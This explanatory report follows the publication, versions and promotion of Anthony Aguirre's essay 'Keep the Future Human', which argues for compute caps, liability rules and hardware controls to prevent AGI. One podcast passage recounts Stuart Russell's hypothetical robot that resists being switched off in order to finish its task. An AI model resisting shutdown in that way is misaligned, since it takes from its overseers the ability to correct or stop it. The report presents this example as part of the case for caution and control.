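# How Anthony Aguirre's essay "Keep the Future Human" was published and distributed

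## What is the essay, and how did it come to be published in March 2025?

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), a 62-page essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that governments should stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all tasks), and that companies should build powerful but controllable tools instead. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology, published the essay in March 2025 on a dedicated website.

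Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who studies cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and was its executive director when the essay came out; a later FLI podcast introduces him as its CEO. His biography on the Keep the Future Human website lists him as a creator of Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts about science and technology.

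### The argument

Aguirre objects to the usual definition of AGI as "human-level" AI, because humans differ widely at any given task and a machine can be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning. He reinterprets the initials to mean AI that combines high autonomy (it acts without supervision), high generality (it handles a broad range of tasks and learns new ones) and high intelligence (it is competent at them), all at or above the level of top human experts. Many systems have only one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is superhuman at one kind of problem. GPT-4 was general, but Aguirre does not count it as strong in either autonomy or intelligence. He worries about systems that combine all three because they would let companies replace people wholesale.

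The dangers Aguirre describes include the concentration of power in a few companies, mass automation, new weapons, war between states that fear a rival's lead, and loss of control over the machines. Much of his case depends on the claim that many of these risks would remain even if the alignment problem, getting advanced AI to reliably do what humans want, were solved. Companies and states would still be racing one another to own AGI, even if it stayed obedient. Readers who expect good engineering to make AGI safe will disagree with this claim.

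Aguirre's urgency depends on a separate claim that AGI is near. He supports it with the steady gains from larger computations, the private and public beliefs of company leaders, and forecasts that gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. The forecasts come from Metaculus, which he helped create, and use definitions of AGI that may not match his.

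Aguirre proposes four measures to "close the Gates", his phrase for preventing AGI and superintelligence by law and by limits on computing power. Most of the numbers are in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

- Compute oversight. Developers would count the computation ("compute") that goes into training and running their models, and report to a regulator any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Good-faith quarterly estimates would do at first. Later the chips themselves would supply cryptographic proof.
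- Compute caps. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, training included, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By Aguirre's estimate, models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the cap stood ten to a hundred times above them.
- Enhanced liability. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would answer for harm whether or not anyone could prove fault, and all the companies responsible for a product would share that liability. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could get back to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
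- Tiered safety standards. Requirements would rise with the number of the three properties in which a system is strong. A system strong in none of them would face no requirements. One strong in all three would need an approved safety plan before training and, before release, a guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level, along with a kill switch that nobody can remove.

Aguirre proposes a hard limit on computation, intended to rule out runaway superintelligence. He concedes that it would probably not stop AGI unless the limit were quite low, so for AGI he relies on liability and licensing. His position is therefore softer than the slogan about closed gates suggests. Superintelligence would be banned until governments agreed to lift the cap, but a company could still lawfully build AGI if it could prove the system safe. He expects the burden of proof and the exposure to lawsuits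 to keep companies from trying.

Enforcement would rely on hardware. A handful of firms make the chips that advanced AI needs, and Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips can also carry security features, like those that let an owner disable a stolen phone. A regulator or manufacturer could license a set amount of computation at a time and shut a system down by withholding the next licence.

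A cap on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI improved at that rate, then after about two and a half years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what had taken 10²⁸. Aguirre accepts that a cap would then not be useful for long. He replies that the agency could lower the limit, and that even a temporary one would gain time and build the institutions for something more durable.

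He instead wants people to build "Tool AI", capable AI that does not combine all three properties and stays under human control. It could be a narrow scientific model, a general system that only answers questions, or several components joined so that people can follow what passes between them. He does not claim that such tools are harmless, but compares the difference between them and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. He also acknowledges that giving up AGI would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that people who wait can still get the benefits later, whereas a mistake made in a hurry might be permanent. He leaves open building more powerful systems one day, after a worldwide discussion and with strong guarantees of safety.

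### From "Close the Gates" to "Keep the Future Human"

Aguirre posted the first version of *Keep the Future Human*, then called "Close the Gates", on 15 November 2023 on arXiv, a public archive where researchers share papers without journal review and can replace them with numbered versions. He replaced it on 30 January 2024, again on 14 September 2024, and finally on 7 March 2025, when he described the new text as a "total rewrite and major expansion". He also updated the paper on SSRN, another research archive, where its entry was posted on 17 November 2023 and last revised on 6 March 2025. Searches can therefore list the essay under 2023, even though it cites AI models from early 2025.

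Aguirre changed the essay's proposals more than its title. He kept wording from the old title in the new subtitle, where he promises to explain why and how to "Close the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence" and what to build instead.

| | Early version, 2023–24 | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to prevent | Superhuman general-purpose AI | Superhuman general-purpose AI | AGI and superintelligence |
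| Cap on training | No figure set | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cap on running speed | No figure set | 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| International overseer | New UN agency | New UN agency | New agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Footnotes | 67 | 90 | 153 |

In the early version, Aguirre used letters instead of numbers for the plan's limits, N for training and M for speed. He had filled in the numbers by September 2024, and six months later he had raised the training limit tenfold and the speed limit ten-thousandfold. By the essay's rough conversion, the older speed limit equals about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a standard chip for AI, and the newer one equals about 100,000.

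The likely reason for the higher cap is the arrival of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through many steps before they answer. Aguirre estimates that a model needs about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person does, and the old cap was at the top of that range. He estimates that o3 would need closer to 10²⁰ to solve a set of visual puzzles at human speed, and the new cap is exactly 10²⁰. Systems that he was by then willing to call manageable would have exceeded the old cap of 10¹⁶.

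Aguirre also restructured the essay. In the earlier versions, the plan for closing what was then a single Gate consisted almost entirely of limits on computation, in four stages: a pause requested by the US government, US oversight of chips and training runs, an international agreement, and international enforcement. It included no liability rules. In 2025 he moved the four stages to an appendix and built the main text around his four measures. Further appendices covered how to count computation, how liability would work and what each safety tier would require. He based both the liability rules and the tiers on the three-part definition of AGI.

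Aguirre also named the alternative "Tool AI" and gave it more space. A section on why the risks of "systems inside the Gate" were manageable was recast in terms of Tool AI and placed within a ten-page chapter on what to build. He changed the last lines to match. "Close the Gates" had ended by urging humanity not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." The last words of *Keep the Future Human* are its title.

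### The launch

The finished text is dated 5 March 2025. The SSRN revision followed on 6 March, the same date the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives for its video version, *We Can't Stop AI* (2025). The arXiv replacement came on 7 March. On 13 March FLI released *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), an interview about the "new essay", and by 14 March it was circulating a recording of Aguirre's talk at the SXSW festival in Texas.

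The website has no launch date on it. The Future of Life Institute's description of the podcast episode includes its address, so the site was probably public by 13 March, although someone could have added the link later. A launch on 5 or 6 March, together with the text and the video, would fit the other dates, but they do not prove it.

### Whose document it is

Aguirre wrote the essay in the first person and presents it as his own view. In a closing note in *The choice before us*, on the Keep the Future Human website, he gives two motives: as a scientist he felt bound to tell the unvarnished truth, and as a person he thought it crucial to act quickly. In the *Acknowledgements* he asks readers not to take the work as FLI's official position, and adds in brackets that the two are compatible. His earlier "Close the Gates" also disclaimed any official status, but did not add that it was compatible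 with FLI's position.

In a footnote, Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan by other writers that would send all frontier AI development through a single international body. Because of the disclaimer, this endorsement commits him and not the institute.

FLI nonetheless played a large part in the publication. The copyright line on the Keep the Future Human website lists the institute directly beneath Aguirre's byline, and corrections go to an FLI email address. Several of the people he thanks for comments on the manuscript worked for FLI, and two of them, the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn, had founded it with him. Taylor Jones and Elyse Fulcher improved the diagrams. Julius Odai, a technologist from outside the staff who had recently taken an AI governance course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, built the web edition. Most of the named readers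 had already commented on "Close the Gates", so people at the institute were involved well before the campaign. The proposals are best attributed to Aguirre, and the decision to publish them under this name to both him and FLI.

Aguirre stated in the earlier versions that he had used no generative AI. For the 2025 text, he disclosed "limited use" of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT for some editing and for red-teaming (looking for weaknesses in the argument). He rated the AI's involvement as 3 out of 10 on a "well-established standard", then admitted that no such standard exists, though he thinks one should.

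## In what forms can the essay be read, watched or heard?

The full text of *Keep the Future Human* is on its website and takes two or three hours to read. Shorter options include a ten-minute executive summary, an interactive summary and a video. There is also an 81-minute interview for people who would rather listen. Much of what a lawmaker or an engineer would need, especially the figures and the means of enforcement, is in chapter 8 and the appendixes.

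### The website

The home page is the shortest version of the argument. Aguirre opens it with the line "We must not build AI to replace humans", sums up his case against AGI and for Tool AI in a few short paragraphs, and then lists his four measures in one line each. The rest of the page has an email sign-up form, quotations from endorsers and a short biography. The page takes a few minutes to read and suits someone deciding whether to go further. It leaves out the reasons for thinking AGI is near, the race between companies and states, and every number in the proposals.

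The full text has its own contents page, where Aguirre suggests a reading order and directs people who want only the main points to the executive summary. Chapter 1 is an introduction. Chapters 2 to 5 give background on AI systems, and chapters 5 to 7 explain why AGI may come soon and what might happen when it does. Chapter 5 belongs to both groups because it uses the technical background to argue that AGI is close. Chapters 8 and 9 contain the proposals, and chapter 10 is a closing appeal, followed by appendixes and acknowledgements.

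The executive summary takes ten minutes to read, less than a tenth of the time needed for the whole essay. It suits an official or a journalist who needs the outline before a meeting, but it is too short to cover much of the technical rules in the appendixes. Readers who already know how companies train neural networks could skip chapters 2 and 3 of the full text. Chapter 4 is harder to skip, because the liability rules and safety tiers in chapter 8 depend on its definition of AGI.

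The Keep the Future Human website first had a plain layout, with a page for each chapter and a button for the PDF at the top. Julius Odai's web edition came later. An early copy of the site's acknowledgements does not mention him, and the thanks to him appear only in the newer design. His edition looks like software documentation, with a menu of all the chapters, a list of the headings on each page and a search box. By November 2026 the contents page had this layout, with the same reading time and suggested route as before.

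The site also later added a banner across the top advertising a newer essay by Aguirre, "Control Inversion". According to its subtitle, superintelligent AI agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Aguirre had already raised this idea in chapter 8 of "Keep the Future Human", *How to not build AGI*, where he imagines a public that has come to see AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". That chapter's page had the banner while it was still in the old layout, so the redesign probably came after "Control Inversion".

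### The compute caps, in brief and in full

The longer text, including the appendixes, explains the proposals in more detail than the home page does. On the home page, Aguirre describes the compute caps in thirteen words: "Hard limits on computational power for AI systems, enforced through law and hardware." Project Liberty's *AGI is coming* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation that wants people to have more control over the internet, used the same line in its account of the essay and didn't tell readers how high the cap would be.

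| | Home page | Chapter 8 | Appendixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total computation | No figure | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cap on speed | No figure | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| What counts towards the total | Not covered | A standards body would decide | Draft definitions and examples |
| Role of the chips | "Hardware", unexplained | Five security functions | Regular permission for clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
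| Size that exempts a developer from strict liability | Not covered | "Small" systems, no figure | At least ten times below the caps |
| Order of events | Not covered | Left to the appendixes | Four stages, starting with a pause |

The figures in *How to not build AGI* are starting points, which Aguirre expects regulators to adjust. A cluster running at the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach the other cap, 10²⁷ FLOP in total, in ten million seconds, or just under four months.

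In a footnote, Aguirre estimates that reaching the reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would take about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, worth about $5 million. The speed cap is a hundred times higher, so at that price the chips for a system at the cap would cost around $500 million. Only a very large operator could have exceeded the cap in early 2025, but a much smaller one would have had to file reports.

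#### What counts

A cap on computation needs a rule for what to count. In chapter 8, Aguirre leaves the details to a standards organisation, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but he drafts a rule in *Appendixes*. It starts from what he calls the "compute causal graph" of an output, which includes every digital calculation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. The graph covers the computation a model does to produce an answer, the model's training and the preparation of its data. If some of the data came from another AI model, that model's training counts too. The graph extends back only to the point where a person significantly changed the material.

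The rule matters because developers often "distil" a small model by training it on the output of a large one. Suppose the large model took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 3 × 10²⁶. Each is below the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP by itself, but Aguirre's rule adds the large model's total to the small one's, which brings the small model to at least 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and puts it over the cap. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, also adds to the total. Rejected trial models do not count towards the total for the one that is kept, so a company could use far more than 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments without breaking the cap.

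In chapter 8, Aguirre applies the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to all the computation behind an output, but in the step-by-step plan and safety tiers of the *Appendixes*, he applies it to training. The difference would affect products that combine several models. If an answer draws on two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ exceeds the cap as worded in chapter 8, but each model is under the cap as worded in the appendixes. Anyone turning the essay into a law would have to choose between the two versions.

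Under the liability appendix, developers could escape strict (no-fault) liability if their system was at least ten times below the caps, which means at most 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would need only credible estimates of the computation involved. A developer who claimed the exemption on other grounds, for example that a system was narrow or passive, would have to prepare a safety case and get an agency or accredited auditor to approve it.

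#### How the chips would enforce it

Only in the longer text does Aguirre explain how hardware could enforce a limit. Besides the metered licences, he lists four functions in *How to not build AGI* that makers could build into AI chips:

- Location. A monitoring station sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres, allowing for the journey there and back. Several stations together could narrow down the position.
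- Approved connections. Each chip would communicate only with others on a fixed list. Training a large model takes very fast links between many chips, so a short list would limit the size of a cluster.
- A speed limit. The chips would refuse to run a model faster than a set rate.
- Attested training. The hardware would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model.

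Aguirre calls whoever holds these controls the "governor". By default it would be the company that sells the chips, but the system could require several parties to sign each permission so that no one party was in charge. He argues that the governor would need only usage readings from the chips, not access to the data or the models. Few companies would have to take part, since one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips.

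The *Appendixes* set out the steps toward hard limits, beginning with a request. The US government would ask companies, on grounds of national security, to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover firms that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to meet the first hardware requirements.

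The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then hold talks. Countries that signed an agreement could get technical help, while export controls would keep high-end hardware from those that did not. The agreed limits would become legally binding in member countries only at the fourth stage. Aguirre sets no date for the third or fourth stage, so it is unclear how long the world would rely on a voluntary pause and American rules.

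#### Drawbacks and political conditions

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre admits several weaknesses of the caps that the home page omits. They would not solve the wider problem of governing AI, and they would affect ever smaller operators as chips improved. He cites a finding that the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $5 million of chips at the reporting threshold would cost about $500,000 after six and a half years, and a rule meant for large companies would apply to many modest ones.

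He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance. In a footnote he concedes that, within a country, his system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have so much control over its use. He thinks this would be safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. Readers who distrust state power may find the concession more important than anything in the short versions.

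The home page and chapter 8 differ most on politics. On the home page, Aguirre calls his measures "politically feasible and possible with today's technology". He begins chapter 8 by supposing that a desire to stop AGI is already widespread and powerful, and says in a footnote that this desire would probably require either an intense campaign of education and advocacy or a major disaster caused by AI. He thinks the United States and China would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, because efforts to prevent great powers from developing a technology they badly want have a poor record.

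His two accounts of the technology differ less. He writes in chapter 8 that the relevant chips already have the features a first version would need. In the *Appendixes* he says that software updates could meet many of the requirements on existing hardware, but that a robust long-term system would require changes to later generations of chips. The home page therefore describes a first version of the controls fairly, but it makes the politics sound much easier than chapter 8 does.

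### The PDF, the archive copies and the paperback

The PDF contains the whole essay and has the date 5 March 2025 in its file name. Readers can use it to print the text, read offline or cite a page. Aguirre's website still offered the same file in November 2026. The PDF is a safer source than the web pages for quoting what he proposed at the launch, because FLI invites corrections and could have changed the web text since.

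Aguirre also put the same 62-page text on arXiv and SSRN. The SSRN entry suits academics because it includes a ready-made citation and a DOI, a permanent identifier for documents. In the abstract he calls for closing the "gates" and building trustworthy tools, but he doesn't mention his four measures or say that the essay contains a detailed plan for regulation.

There is also a limited-edition paperback. FLI promised a copy to every prize-winner in its *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* (2025) but did not mention there whether it would also sell the book.

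### The interactive summary

The interactive summary presents the essay's main points on a subdomain of the main site. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered it alongside the full text in its March 2025 newsletter, titled *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, and called the format "helpful". Readers who do not want to start with a long page of prose can use it instead of the executive summary.

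FLI later used the same subdomain for the agenda of a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans and for the text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In November 2026 the main site still linked to the summary in the menu on Aguirre's contents page, between the home page and the essay. The link is good evidence that FLI still meant people to use the summary, though it doesn't prove that the page worked.

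### Video and audio

The launch video is titled *We Can't Stop AI – Here's What To Do Instead*. The title fits Aguirre's position if "AI" means the whole technology and "instead" refers to Tool AI. He writes on the home page that people cannot prevent AI systems in general from being built, and should not try, because the benefits are so great. The title seems to contradict the essay if "AI" is read as AGI, which Aguirre insists in chapter 8 is not inevitable. On its page for the video, the Future of Life Institute gives only the title and date, with no running time, maker or view count.

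FLI evidently wanted more visual versions of the essay. In September 2025, its wish list for the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* included a 10-to-15-minute video essay covering all the main arguments, an animated explainer and a comic book. FLI also asked for an infographic or interactive page to convey the appendixes, the essay's most technical and least narrative part, and for the diagrams it said the essay "should have had but didn't".

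The main audio version is the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview of 13 March 2025, which runs for 81 minutes according to the institute's listing on the directory Podcast Addict. Aguirre answers questions about the essay and does not read it aloud. The episode also has a video version.

The interview's emphasis differs from the essay's. According to the Future of Life Institute's timestamps, the host and Aguirre spend about half an hour on how governments could coordinate a slowdown, the need for international agreement, the monitoring of training runs, and how reasoning models affect limits on computation. The ten minutes on reasoning models are a useful companion to chapter 8, because a cap on training alone is less effective when models do more of their work while answering. The host and Aguirre spend about ten more minutes on why solving alignment would not be enough.

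The episode has a six-minute segment on Tool AI, which has a whole chapter in the essay. No segment title mentions liability or the safety tiers, two of the essay's four measures, so a listener may hear little about them. The final 20 minutes cover disagreements about AI and the early days of concern about its risks. The episode suits someone who wants to hear Aguirre respond to questions, but it doesn't replace the text for anyone who needs the full proposals.

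No narrated edition or translation of the essay appears to exist.

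## How was the essay promoted to the public and to policymakers?

FLI promoted *Keep the Future Human* through its website, newsletter and social media, and Aguirre presented the argument at a technology festival and on podcasts. Newspapers don't seem to have covered it. Nine days after the date on the essay, FLI also sent the White House a list of AI recommendations, but the list doesn't mention the essay.

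### FLI's own channels

In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute's home page featured the essay in three places. A banner headed "Happening now" announced it, a panel further down linked to its website, and it came first in a list of current projects. Each notice called for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence, but none described the four measures Aguirre proposed for doing so.

FLI's March newsletter listed the essay second, after FLI's recommendations to the White House. The item linked to the full essay, the interactive summary and several videos, including FLI's podcast interview with Aguirre. FLI reported that the newsletter had more than 44,000 subscribers, although its home page listed 41,000 at about the same time. Both figures count people who signed up, so probably far fewer opened that issue or followed a link.

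Aguirre had asked readers not to take the essay as the official position of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI nonetheless adopted his appeal in its newsletter, writing "Let's close the gates to AGI". Neither the newsletter nor the notices on FLI's home page included his disclaimer.

On 14 March FLI posted a recording of Aguirre's festival talk on social media. The post quoted his most alarming lines, in which he called AGI a competitor and likened it to a different species, but it didn't mention the essay.

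### The SXSW talk

Aguirre gave the talk on 9 March at an FLI-sponsored event that the news site Axios held during SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *"AI is here to stay" and it can make lives better* (2025), the site's journalists interviewed Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Sarah Bird of Microsoft and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Aguirre appeared in a separate conversation, which Axios reported under the heading "Content from sponsored segment". His place on the programme probably came with the sponsorship, so it doesn't show that Axios' editors were interested in the essay, which their report doesn't mention.

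Aguirre told the audience that nearly every technology in history had been a tool people designed to extend their own abilities, but that companies were now moving towards systems that make their own plans and can have their own goals. He said people could go on using AI as a tool or build AGI that "makes us replaceable".

Axios quotes no one challenging Aguirre, but the other guests took a calmer view. Rounds said that AI was not going away and should be managed well. He thought that with the right investment, it could probably help cure cancer within five years. Aguirre could accept much of this, since he wants AI tools for medicine.

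Toner disagreed with Aguirre more directly, at least about timing. She expected very radical change over five, ten or fifteen years, which would leave a lot of time to act. Aguirre's essay cites forecasts of an even chance that AGI would arrive within two to five years. If Toner is right, governments have less reason to rush into an emergency pause.

FLI gave the recorded conversation its own page, *Axios House SXSW* (2025), dated 11 September, six months after the festival.

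### The podcasts

Aguirre discussed the essay in an interview with Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis and Paris Martineau, the hosts of the technology podcast Intelligent Machines, in the episode of 19 March, *Flippin' the Bird* (2025). The episode lasts almost four hours and covers more than two dozen other subjects, from Nvidia's annual conference to the auction of an old Twitter sign.

*Beyond Tool AI* (Gonzalez, 2025) is the show's written account of the interview. It is labeled "AI-created, human-edited", so anyone quoting Aguirre should check the words against the recording.

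Aguirre put the chance of autonomous general intelligence at "nearly 100%" if research continued on its current path. Martineau challenged his confidence that technology companies could build superintelligence. Aguirre replied that they were putting more money and talent into it than had gone into any other endeavour, and that AI was improving on every measure. This supports his view that progress will continue, but heavy spending does not guarantee success.

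Laporte asked why such a system would threaten anyone. Aguirre gave three reasons:

- Nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, and its developers do not understand it well enough to predict what it will do.
- A system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources. Aguirre borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off because it could not then deliver the coffee.
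- Control becomes harder as systems become faster and more capable than the people supervising them.

Aguirre then set out three choices: not build AGI, build it and keep it under strict control, or build it without control and make sure that it shared human values. He said that people knew how to do only the first. That is true of the engineering, but there is still the political problem of getting every company and government that could build AGI to hold back.

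Laporte raised this problem by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first. Aguirre answered that no comparable enemy was about to build AGI and that people "could easily not build these things". In the essay, he is less optimistic about the politics, especially regarding the United States and China. Listeners who worry about China would probably have found the essay's answer more convincing than the one he gave Laporte.

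Aguirre also appeared on episode 62 of For Humanity, a podcast about the risks of AI with an audience already concerned about the subject. Its host says that FLI approached the show. The host sympathized with the cause but criticized FLI for spending so little on it.

In July Aguirre discussed similar ideas with Spencer Greenberg in *AI* (2025), an episode of Clearer Thinking. Its subtitle, "Autonomous or controllable? Pick one", is close to the essay's argument. By then the conversation had turned to whether anyone could control a superintelligent system at all, which became the subject of Aguirre's next essay, "Control Inversion".

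### Press coverage and endorsements

No newspaper report or independent review of the essay has turned up. The closest thing to outside written coverage is the brief account in Project Liberty's newsletter.

FLI got some press attention that month, but for its recommendations to the White House rather than for the essay. In its newsletter, it pointed to coverage by Politico and by Hard Fork, a *New York Times* podcast. Hard Fork's *A.I. Action Plans + The College Student Who Broke Job Interviews* (2025) was about the wish lists that technology companies and others had sent to the administration.

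The essay's home page has three endorsements. They seem to suit different audiences, though Aguirre does not explain there why he or FLI chose them.

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs a centre for research on safe AI. His support would help most with readers who doubt that Aguirre, a physicist, can judge the dangers of AI. Russell calls the creation of AGI "suicidal" and argues that people can have the benefits without it. He is blunter than Aguirre, who leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems one day. Russell's bluntness could put off an official who wants to appear moderate.

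Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, author and composer, is better placed to reach people outside AI research and government. In two short sentences, he calls the essay the "most actionable approach to AI" and recommends it to anyone who cares about people, without mentioning regulation. Calling it actionable might reassure readers who expect only a warning.

Brad Carson's endorsement is the most useful one for lawmakers. Carson is a former congressman and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy. He praises the essay for supporting innovation and scientific progress while protecting national security and public safety. He doesn't mention AGI or a ban, so a member of Congress could repeat his endorsement without supporting a limit on computing power.

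Three well-known people publicly recommended the essay, but their endorsements are too short to show what any of them thought of the caps, the liability rules or the plan for an international agreement.

### The recommendations to the White House

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its clearest approach to policymakers in March 2025 with *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), dated 14 March. It was a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a plan the Trump administration was preparing. Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, wrote the submission. He had previously spent 20 years as a senior adviser to John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader. Van Beek does not cite the essay or mention Aguirre.

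The two documents have some ideas in common, but the submission is not a short version of the essay.

| Measure in the essay | Nearest proposal in the submission | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compute oversight | Renewable licences and location checks for chips in large clusters | Aimed mainly at foreign adversaries; no threshold given |
| Compute caps | Moratorium on AI that could escape human control | Depends on what a system can do, with no limit on computation |
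| Enhanced liability | None | The submission asks for penalties only for AI with superhuman powers of persuasion |
| Tiered safety standards | Off-switches for all advanced AI; reports of serious security incidents within 72 hours | No tiers and no approval before training or release |

The moratorium comes first in the submission and is the part closest to the essay's purpose. It would cover future systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. Van Beek says a pause would give the government time to develop safeguards, but he does not explain how officials would decide which systems it covered. They would have to judge systems that nobody had yet built, whereas a regulator could enforce Aguirre's cap by counting computations.

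The two overlap most in their proposals for chips. Van Beek wants advanced chips to stop working if their owner fails to renew a licence or moves them outside an approved area, and Aguirre proposes much the same technology. Van Beek may have taken the idea from elsewhere, since the submission cites a 2024 report on hardware controls by James Petrie and colleagues. Aguirre would use the chips to limit everyone's computing power, while Van Beek presents them as a way to keep foreign adversaries from getting American models.

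Van Beek also tailored the submission to the sitting president. He argues that an uncontrollable AI could take power away from the presidency, and he asks for a council of religious leaders under the White House Faith Office. He describes AI leadership as a way to maintain America's "global dominance". The submission contains no plan for talks with China, which are essential to the later stages of Aguirre's proposal. Van Beek uses the term AGI only in a section on jobs, where he warns that it could replace whole categories of work. Aguirre treats replacement as a central reason not to build AGI, but Van Beek asks the Labor Department for a plan to track and mitigate AI's effect on jobs.

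Because of these differences, the submission is a better guide than the essay to what FLI officially asked Washington to do. FLI did not ask for a ban on building AGI in the submission, although the moratorium might have covered some AGI systems.

The administration published its plan on 23 July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes a plan to remove regulations, build infrastructure and support open-source AI. The entry's summary includes no moratorium or limit on computation. FLI had asked for export controls on the most dangerous models, including open-source ones. The plan also supports AI evaluations and biosecurity measures, but these were common requests, so their inclusion is weak evidence that FLI influenced the plan.

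In its March newsletter and on the essay's home page, FLI did not report any briefing or hearing on the essay, printed copies sent to legislators, or citations in official documents. Senator Rounds spoke at the event where Aguirre gave his talk, but he may not have heard the talk or received the essay. Carson had left Congress before he endorsed the essay, so his endorsement doesn't show that it reached sitting legislators.

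### The dispute over FLI's spending

The host of For Humanity said that FLI had received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency in 2021 and objected that it was spending too little of it on telling the public about AI. The sum roughly matches the endowment of $665.8 million that Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article gives for that year. However, the value of cryptocurrency can change quickly, so the figure does not show how much FLI had available in 2025.

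Aguirre's own reasoning gives some support to the objection. He says in the essay that stopping AGI will probably take an intense public campaign or a disaster, so an organisation with that much money might be expected to pay for such a campaign.

FLI began to fund more public communication in the month the essay came out. Its new Digital Media Accelerator offered money to people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters about the risks of AI. The *Digital Media Accelerator* page says that FLI especially wants creators who will regularly cover AI safety, and that they must disclose its support. The page also promotes "controllable, reliable Tool AI", as the essay does.

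The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that the accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to the application form, FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the 2021 endowment. The accelerator alone is unlikely to have satisfied the host, but FLI's full communications budget was larger because it also pays for its own films, events and contests.

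Other groups' experience suggests that paying creators can bring in a much larger audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million. Reaching more people does not necessarily change their minds, though. Hank Green, whose science channel made a sponsored video with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he still leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that the money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it.

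The accelerator gave the essay itself little publicity. In April 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed *Keep the Future Human* among the related projects at the bottom of the accelerator's page. By September 2026, the institute had replaced it with "Control Inversion" and a public statement against unsafe superintelligence.

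## How did the prize contest and later events reuse the essay?

Six months after publishing *Keep the Future Human*, FLI offered more than $100,000 in prizes for turning it into games, films, stories and other digital works. Several winning works kept Aguirre's definition of AGI or his proposals for preventing it. In January 2026, FLI reused the essay's title for a meeting in New Orleans where campaigners worked on a declaration about AI. The declaration has much the same general aim as the essay, but it contains no limits on computing power and doesn't mention AGI.

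### How the contest worked

FLI launched the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* on 3 September 2025 and accepted entries from 1 to 30 November. It planned to send entrants their results in early December and announce the winners in mid-December. People of any age could enter from anywhere, alone or in a team, as long as the work had an English version.

FLI wrote the rules so that the contest would help distribute the essay. It advised entrants to set aside two or three hours to read the essay first. An entry could take no more than 20 minutes to get through, or about 3,500 words for a written piece, so it had to leave out most of the essay.

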